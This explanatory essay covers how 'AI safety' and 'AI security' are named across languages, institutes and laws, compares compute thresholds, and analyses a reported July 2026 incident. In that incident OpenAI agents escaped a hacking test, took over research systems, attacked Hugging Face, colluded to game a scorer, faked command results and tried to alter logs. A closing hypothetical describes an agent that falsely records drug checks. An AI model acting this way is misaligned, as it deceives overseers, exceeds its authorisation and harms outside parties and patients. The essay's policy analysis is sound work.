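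In English, safety usually means protection from accidents or from the system itself, and security means protection from deliberate attacks. For example, biosafety rules protect laboratory staff from being infected by a virus, while biosecurity rules protect the virus from being stolen.

AI doesn't fit the division between safety and security well. Stealing a model's weights is clearly a security matter, and an AI agent wiping a database by mistake is a safety matter. But if a chatbot helps a stranger make a nerve agent, its developer will probably see a failure of safety training, while the police will see a security threat. A scheming model is even harder to place, because the fault is in the system itself but the system acts like an attacker.

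### Languages with one word for both

German speakers use *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, Spanish speakers use *seguridad*, and Chinese speakers use *anquan* (安全). Specialists can still separate the two. The International Atomic Energy Agency writes *seguridad tecnológica* for nuclear safety and *seguridad física* for nuclear security in its Spanish documents, and it uses a separate word, *anbao*, for nuclear security in Chinese. But in ordinary prose, readers have to work out from context which one the writer means.

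The German word *Sicherheit* means both "safety" and "security", so a German newspaper could call the British institute the *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* both before and after its name changed in February 2025, and readers would not notice the change. Translators from Chinese must choose one of the two English words for *anquan*. In 2024 China's committee for cybersecurity standards, which has *anquan* in its own name, published a framework for governing AI *anquan*. The framework's official English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but "AI Security" would have been just as defensible, since the document covers both faults in models and attacks on them.

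The French words *sécurité* and *sûreté* don't correspond neatly to "security" and "safety". In aviation, *sécurité* means protection from accidents and *sûreté* means protection from hijackers and bombs. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means preventing accidents, and French law uses *sécurité nucléaire* for a wider category that includes accident prevention and defence against sabotage. Anyone translating "AI safety" into French has to choose between these conventions.

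EU laws have equal force in all 24 official languages, so such choices can matter in court. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions harm to both "safety" and "public security":

| Language | Wording in Article 3 |
|---|---|
| English | "public health, safety, public security" |
| German | "die öffentliche Gesundheit, die Sicherheit, die öffentliche Sicherheit" |
| Spanish | "la salud pública, la seguridad, la seguridad pública" |
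| French | "la santé publique, la sûreté, la sécurité publique" |

In German and Spanish, the two items differ only in the adjective "public". A German reader could take the first item to mean security in general, which would make the second redundant. Judges usually avoid such readings, and they consider the purpose of the law when language versions seem to differ, so a court would probably arrive at the English meaning. The French version uses two different nouns here but isn't consistent, since elsewhere in the Act it translates "safety component" as *composant de sécurité*.

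The founders of institutes in Japan, South Korea, France and China had to make similar choices:

| Country and launch | Name in its own language | Literal meaning | Usual English name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 2024 | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート | The English words "AI Safety Institute" in Japanese script | AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea, November 2024 | 인공지능안전연구소 | AI safety research institute | AI Safety Institute |
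| France, early 2025 | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | National institute for the evaluation and safety (or security) of AI | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security |
| China, February 2025 | 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 | China AI development and safety (or security) research network | China AI Safety and Development Association |

Japanese officials used *sēfuti*, a transliteration of the English word "safety", in their institute's name instead of *anzen*, the ordinary Japanese word. This linked the institute to its British and American counterparts, both of which have since changed their names. The Korean institute's name specifies safety as clearly as the English word does, because Korean has separate everyday words for safety (*anjeon*) and security (*boan*).

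The French government built its institute from existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, and this supports translating the *sécurité* in the institute's name as "security". But CeSIA, a French nonprofit that works on severe risks from AI, translates the *sécurité* in its own name as "safety".

The Chinese body's name changes most in translation. The English name puts safety first, where the Chinese name has development before *anquan*, and it replaces "research network" with "association". The founders probably wanted foreign safety institutes to recognise the body as a counterpart, although it links existing Chinese research groups and is not a government testing agency.

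### What changed in Britain

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's renaming at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

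The announcement was somewhat inconsistent about how much would change. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But the press release also announced a new team to work on criminal misuse with the interior ministry, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

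That last statement changed the institute's remit. According to eWeek, the institute set out in 2023 to "explore all the risks", from social harms such as bias to the extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI. The government therefore dropped some of the social harms from the list, which leaves the question of whether it also dropped loss of control.

Kyle addressed this in a written statement to Parliament ten days after the Munich speech. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), which republishes parliamentary records, he cited the International AI Safety Report, by a panel led by Yoshua Bengio. He said that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves", and that the renamed institute would be critical to dealing with them. Another minister repeated the statement in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

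The institute's later work matches that promise. Before the renaming, it had tested models for knowledge of chemistry and biology, hacking skills, ability to act as agents and resistance to jailbreaks. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether an AI agent could obtain money and computing power and copy itself to new machines. That July it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on alignment. Its testers also recorded the unauthorised attacks by Anthropic and OpenAI models in July 2026. Hogarth chaired the institute before and after the change, and the institute added the new crime team to its existing staff.

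AI Now, an American research institute that studies the social effects of AI, raised a different objection in its statement on the renaming. AI Now (2025) argued that the partnership with the defence laboratory showed the government turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could endanger national security. This concern applies whether or not the renamed institute studies misalignment, because it could do excellent research on scheming while also helping the armed forces adopt systems that they should not trust.

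### What changed in the United States

The American institute lost its original political support in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

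The word "demonstrable" excludes dangers that are hard to show directly. A tester can show today that a model helps a novice with chemistry, but in 2025 the case that a model might deceive its overseers and escape rested mostly on experiments and argument. The incidents of 2026 have made that danger easier to demonstrate.

The centre also got a new relationship with companies. It would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI, according to slides that NIST (2025) presented to its advisory committee that month. Another NIST presentation listed the centre's priorities the following March. NIST (2026) named five:

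- spreading AI through the American economy;
- shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

Misalignment might come under "secure deployment", but nothing on the list requires the centre to study it. Writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao (2025) called the renaming a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities". He contrasted reducing long-term risk and holding companies accountable with putting innovation, speed and global competition first. The priorities NIST listed nine months later support his reading.

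The institute kept testing models after it was renamed, and it gained access to models from more companies. Under its old name, it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre renegotiated these agreements to match Lutnick's directions and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

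The published results changed more. In late 2024, before the renaming, the institute and its British counterpart jointly published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The best-known evaluation after the renaming covered DeepSeek's Chinese models, which the centre judged less capable and less secure than American ones. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing such assessments, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

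The centre's leadership was unstable too. According to the AP story, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the acting head of the centre now also runs its parent agency. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the AP that political appointees might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

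By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopted after Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". This time little more than the name changed. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's remit in the same sentence as in June 2025, except that "AI systems" has become "SI systems".

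A State Department cable extended the new "super intelligence" wording to speeches and official titles but left historical records unchanged, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Usage is uneven. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that introduces a programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Governor Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

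The centre still publishes guidance, so the AP's statement that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone compared with other sources. The centre has also issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, so this guidance deals with something very close to loss of control, although the word "safety" is no longer in the centre's name.

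### A shift in federal policy

In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service described "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security in federal policy. It gave encoding alignment with human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security.

Official language did shift from "safety" to "security", but less neatly than the examples suggest. Biden's order had both "safe" and "secure" in its title but didn't define alignment. Trump's Executive Order 14409, which the research service was explaining, selects models by how well they can attack computers, not by how well their owners protect the models. The British government uses "security" even more broadly, to include biological weapons and fraud. An official who hears that policy has moved to "AI security" can't tell from the phrase whether the aim is to protect a model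 from thieves, the public from criminals who use it, or everyone from the model itself.

The motives behind the new policy were also mixed. The Arms Control Association lists "rogue behavior by advanced AI models" among the reasons the administration became more cautious in June 2026. If this is correct, a problem that researchers would classify as safety helped produce a policy with "security" in its title.

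State legislators kept using the word "safety" despite the federal government's change of vocabulary. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both have "safety" in their full titles, and Illinois enacted its law a month after Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

A bipartisan bill in Congress would give the federal centre a permanent legal basis and rename it again, as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The initials would return to CAISI, but the S would stand for "security" instead of "standards".

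### The network that gave up both words

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on November 21, 2024. The Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

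In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The regulatory news service MLex dated the announcement to December 8 in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The official reason, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was that the "re-focus" reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

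That explains why the members added the new words, but not why they removed "safety". The network's two best-known members had already dropped the word from their own names, and the American government was unlikely to promote it abroad after rejecting it at home. A neutral name about measurement was probably the easiest for all ten members to accept, though no public document confirms this.

The new name suits the network's work. Before the change, its members had tested models together, partly to find out why institutes got different results from the same model. Since then they have met in Seoul and published advice on good evaluation practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents as a way to build trust and help countries adopt AI. Britain also became the network's coordinator, whereas the United States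 had been its first chair.

"Measurement" has an advantage over "safety" and "security" because a network's members can use it without agreeing on which danger matters most. A test of whether a model hides its abilities is useful both to someone worried about scheming and to someone worried about a faulty product. However, a network could spend years refining tests of chatbots' accuracy in many languages and never examine misalignment, and its work would still fit its name.

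### The Paris Call

Both words returned to an international text on November 9, 2026. President Emmanuel Macron brought government and company leaders together in Paris, where they signed a declaration titled in English *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The EU code of practice also has both words in the title of its chapter on systemic risk.

On the French president's website, the declaration is titled *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Élysée, 2026). The title uses one word, *sécurité*, evidently for both "safety" and "security", so a French reader who sees only the title could think that the leaders had met to discuss cyberattacks. The opening sentence does distinguish the two meanings, with *sûre, sécurisée* for "safe, secure".

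Turkish can keep "safety" and "security" distinct by using two nouns, *emniyet* and *güvenlik*. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), from the state news agency Anadolu, uses both nouns for the title but only *güvenlik* in its own headline. Headline writers like short words, so the distinction can disappear in everyday use even in a language that has it.

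The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full on the Dutch government's website, is unusually direct about misalignment. Signatories agree to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to dangerous misuse and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The declaration also calls for sharing information on "AI control incidents". Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. The wording on control is much more specific than in the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier.

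The signatories were less demanding about enforcement. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and its sentence on outside evaluation of models contains both "as appropriate" and "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks teeth. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not the United States or China.

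In the declaration, the nine governments also recognise that the renamed network could help make evaluations comparable. They asked for its help with both safety and security, although its name contains neither word.

### Whether "security" leaves out misalignment

Critics of the word "security" argue that it directs attention to enemies. An official with a security remit will look first for spies, criminals and terrorists, and may assume that a model is harmless until somebody misuses it, although a misaligned model can cause harm without being misused.

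Security specialists have long worried about insiders, such as a bank employee who misuses valid passwords. Researchers in AI control, a branch of AI safety, apply the same approach to models. They assume that a model may be working against its owners, and design monitoring and access limits that would contain it if it were. Scheming by a model therefore fits a security remit quite well. The word "security" fits less well when there is no adversary, for example if a model gave thousands of doctors the same slightly wrong dose.

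The British case is the best test of the claim, because Britain replaced "safety" with "security" and changed little else about the institute's structure. The institute continued its research on alignment and self-replication but dropped bias as a focus. The American centre lost much of its earlier focus, but "security" has never been in its name, so its shift is better evidence about the word "innovation", or about the administration that chose it.

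Funding figures offer little support for the practical argument that researchers should accept "security" to keep their jobs, because an institute with an unfashionable name can lose its funding. Britain had committed £100 million to the institute's forerunner in 2023, well before the renaming. In the United States, Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, when its name still included "safety", and up to $10 million for its successor in fiscal 2026. According to the AP, $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

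The House bill, which would put "security" in the centre's name, would authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until legislators had a better idea of the cost. Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. The hacking abilities of recent models may have won the bill more votes than the new name did.

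A more modest and more plausible version of the reply is that giving the American institute a name the Trump administration liked may have saved its technical team and its access to unreleased models. In early 2025 the administration was cancelling Biden's AI policies and cutting staff across the government, and it could have closed the institute. Nobody can check what would have happened under the old name. The argument applies mainly to the American institute, because the British government was under no similar pressure to abolish its own. The American team survived, but its model evaluations are no longer public.

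## The definitions compared on numbers and on one real incident

Renaming an institute does not change any company's duties, which depend on the legal definitions. These definitions differ in legal force, in whom they cover and in how much harm they require.

| Term and text | Legal status | Who is covered | Harm threshold | Does the model's own conduct count? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
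| Dual-use foundation model, Biden's order | Revoked in January 2025 | In practice, developers above 10^26 operations | "Serious risk", no figure | Yes, evading control by deception | Commerce Department set the reporting conditions |
| Systemic risk, EU AI Act | In force | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 | "Significant impact" on the EU market, no figure | Only in the preamble | Commission, then the EU's courts |
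| Loss of control, EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signatories with systemic-risk models | None; companies set their own risk tiers | Yes | Company first, then the AI Office |
| Critical harm, SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Mass casualties or $500 million for most harms | Yes, if a human's similar act would be a crime | Developer first, then a court |
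| Catastrophic risk, California, New York and Illinois | Enacted; New York's law starts in January 2027 | Developers above 10^26; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Yes, including evading control | Developer first, then the state |
| Covered frontier model, Trump's order | In force, but voluntary | Developers that submit a model | None; a secret score for hacking | No, only ability | Director of the NSA |
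| Loss-of-control scenario, S. 2938 | Bill | For duties, developers above 10^26 | None for most items | Yes | Energy Department |
| Superintelligence, Sanders–Casar bill | Bill | Anyone who builds, owns, funds or deploys it | None | No, only ability | A new department and the criminal courts |

Several of these texts replace intention with conduct, though not completely. California's rule on deception still depends on whether a model deceived its developer "to subvert" controls.

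Some drafters also replaced "existential" with a figure for deaths or damage. The law can then apply to disasters far short of human extinction, but an accident that kills 51 people gets the same label as one that ends civilisation. EU legislators used no figure, and the sponsors of the two bills in Congress kept references to humanity.

Most of the texts also use the number of training operations as a proxy for dangerous ability, at least when deciding which companies have duties.

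### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens it trains on, then by six. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the American 10^26? |
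|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The models in the first two rows are close to ones that Meta released in 2024. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would also cover the second model, because it starts at the EU's figure.

The largest model exceeds the American threshold by a fifth. If its developer had used 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold. California also counts later fine-tuning, so the developer could then use only another 4 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune the model before the law applied.

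A model's total size can mislead, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the estimate of training compute. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU threshold.

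### How well computation tracks ability

Training computation is at least a better guide to a model's capability than its size. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion, so their estimated training computation is almost the same, at 7.2 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

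A compute threshold that nobody updates will miss increasingly capable models over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of skill at predicting text halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 27 months. The rate is a rough estimate (the plausible range was five to 14 months), and it is based on models from before 2024 and on text prediction, not hacking or biology.

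Distillation is a faster way to make a capable model that stays under the compute threshold. In early 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on examples produced mostly by its much larger R1. The small model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without R1's examples, it scored 47%. The fine-tuning itself adds very little to the compute counted toward the threshold.

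A developer can also give a finished model more computing time to answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored 74% on the same kind of competition with one attempt per problem, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Its training computation was the same in both cases. The legal thresholds mostly exclude this extra computation, although it can make a model more dangerous as well as more accurate.

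The computation count is still useful for deciding which developers should test their models, because the strongest models have generally needed a lot of computation. But a count below the threshold doesn't show that a model is safe.

### Regulating companies instead

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier rules to companies instead of individual models. The law could select companies by, for example, their yearly spending on AI research and development, so a developer could not escape the rules by keeping one model just under a threshold. The rules could also cover practices that don't depend on any single model, such as how a company secures its servers and supervises the AI agents working inside it.

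California has partly adopted this idea by adding a revenue threshold to its computing threshold. Revenue is a poor measure because a laboratory with billions from investors and no product could build a very capable model and still count as small. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory.

Neither measure would catch a small firm that cheaply distilled a dangerous model. A spending test might also cover a company that spends its large AI budget on choosing advertisements. A company test is therefore best used as an addition, with some power to cover a particular model that performs alarmingly well, as the Commission has under the AI Act. The events of July 2026 strengthen the case for a company test, because much of what went wrong concerned one company's internal systems and involved more than one model.

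### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and then Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved.

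METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents meant to work separately used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

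The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Many joined the attack to learn how to trick the scorer. OpenAI found that the effort did not improve their scores, and that the agents behind the incident were using very large amounts of reasoning, which a count of training operations would not include.

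Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed its part the next day.

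OpenAI calls the agents' actions dangerous and says "no human directed" them. People had told the models to hack, but only inside the test. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and considered going ahead anyway. When one agent paused because of such a doubt, another told it to proceed and gave it six minutes.

The outside investigators had a narrow brief and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, or check the company's own report. An internal OpenAI team had noticed a message board and forbidden internet access in late May, so it still matters who knew what, and when.

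### Whether California's law required a report

SB 53 was in force, but nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves only the rule on deception, which requires no prior harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed this rule phrase by phrase in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found doubts about each phrase, some of which have since changed.

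It was unclear from the public accounts of the time whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and so whether they had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. The August investigation found faked command results in more than 7% of the records it examined. Agents had also tried and failed to alter the records of their actions. But the fakes were trials that were easy to notice, and Greenblatt writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

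Tricking OpenAI's scorer can be read as deception "against the frontier developer", because the scorer belongs to OpenAI and its staff rely on the results. A company could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. That argument doesn't work for the attempts to alter records, because people use records for monitoring, and the rule doesn't require the deception to succeed.

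The rule excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* applies that exclusion to the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the text, because "this behavior" refers to deception.

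The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with limited losses far short of mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and note that most improvements in AI add some risk. But the incident revealed more than improved ability, because hundreds of agents attacked an outside company unprompted. The statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe. A cautious lawyer could have advised OpenAI to report the incident, but it would be much harder to prove that OpenAI broke the law by not reporting it.

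California's Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view on August 10, more than two weeks before the evidence of faked results appeared. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

If the rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to send the state a report within 15 days, though Arnold and Llerena point out that the report would need little more than a date and a short summary. The regular summaries of internal risk that large developers send to Cal OES are better suited to this incident. OpenAI could hardly leave it out of its next summary, but the public won't see that summary.

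The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes a change that OpenAI suggested to SB 53. Developers would have to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face regardless of whether it involved deception. It would not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research systems, because no third party was involved, even though the takeover gave the earliest warning.

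### Whether EU law required one

The AI Act's reporting duty depends on whether a model has been "placed on the market". Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside this duty, because the Act excludes testing before release and the main model was unreleased. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, answered that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

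The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials that gather data about an AI system, so an escape fits it badly, even though the attack was on a real company's servers.

The case for a duty to report is more direct for GPT-5.6 Sol. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol is a released product, available in Europe, whose provider has duties under the Act. Sol's agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, so OpenAI might have had to report that part even if the research model was exempt. This argument depends on dates, since Sol launched broadly only in July. It would also be odd for the duty to depend on the model responsible for about a twentieth of the activity.

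Even for a released model, the duty to report applies only if the incident is "serious". Herbosch argues that this one was reportable. A narrower reading is that stolen test data and a costly clean-up don't amount to serious harm to property, and that the theft infringed fundamental rights only if it exposed personal information.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, Euractiv found, so nobody had to settle these questions, and the report doesn't establish that the law required one. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI also reported its agents' earlier takeover of a German website. Euractiv says it did not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed a filing. The takeover caused no demonstrated harm, which makes a duty to report it even harder to establish.

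The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, applies more easily because its commitments cover a model's whole life. Whether the incident was a loss of control under the code depends on the word "reliably" in its definition. OpenAI could still shut the models down by stopping the test runs once it understood what was happening, but for days it could not reliably direct them, and the agents rebuilt the message board after staff cleared it. On that reading, the incident was a loss of control, and OpenAI should revise its risk assessment. The code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches also applies, because OpenAI's own systems had suffered one.

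### The same break-in under the other texts

SB 1047 would not have classed the break-in as a critical harm, because the damage was too small. Its reporting rule was broader than SB 53's, but whether it covered the break-in would have depended on the word "demonstrably", since the event had to show an increased risk of critical harm. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the incident. He is defending his own bill, but his reading is plausible, because a successful attack on an outside company is better evidence of risk than a test score.

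Biden's order classified models and had no general rule for incidents. The research model would probably have met the cyber example in its definition if "a wide range of targets" includes the several systems the agents broke into. The reduced safeguards would not have affected this. If the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had to report the results of its hacking tests. Under Trump's order, the model might well be "covered", though only officials know the threshold. Being covered would have no effect, because the scheme is voluntary and designed around releases, and OpenAI did not plan to release this model.

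The break-in would easily count as a loss-of-control scenario under S. 2938. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective "far beyond what researchers intended". The bill's criteria include operating beyond the intended scope, and meeting one criterion is enough, even if the agent arguably didn't adopt a new goal, which is another. OpenAI would have to answer the Energy Department's questions but could face no penalty for the event itself. The Sanders–Casar bill would treat the ability to get around restrictions and hack as a forbidden precursor of superintelligence. Unless an exemption for licensed research applied, people at OpenAI could face prison for building or keeping the model, even if it had never left the test.

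### A year of small harms

Suppose thousands of pharmacies use an agent built on one widely sold model, which was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The agent is supposed to check each repeat prescription for dangerous drug combinations. When it is busy, it sometimes skips the check but records that it did one. Over a year, 120 patients suffer serious harm, with no more than two from the same pharmacy.

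The case easily exceeds California's casualty figure, but the words "single incident" probably rule it out. A lawyer could argue that one flaw in the model makes it one incident. Even then, the harm would have to come from one of the listed behaviours, and false record-keeping is not a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the four named crimes. The rule on deception doesn't apply either, because the agent deceived pharmacists, not the developer. The best argument for a report is that the agent was out of control when it injured someone, but any pharmacist could have switched it off.

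SB 1047 did not require the harm to come from a single incident, but 120 scattered injuries might not count as "mass casualties". Trump's order would not cover the case because the agent hacked nothing. Under S. 2938, each false record would count as scheming if it was meant to mislead the pharmacists.

EU law handles this case much better than it handles the break-in. The model is on the market, and serious harm to one patient's health is enough to count as a serious incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes a Commission reporting template that lets a provider group similar incidents, so the pattern could reach the AI Office in one report. But the developer would first have to learn of the injuries from pharmacies that may each have seen only one.
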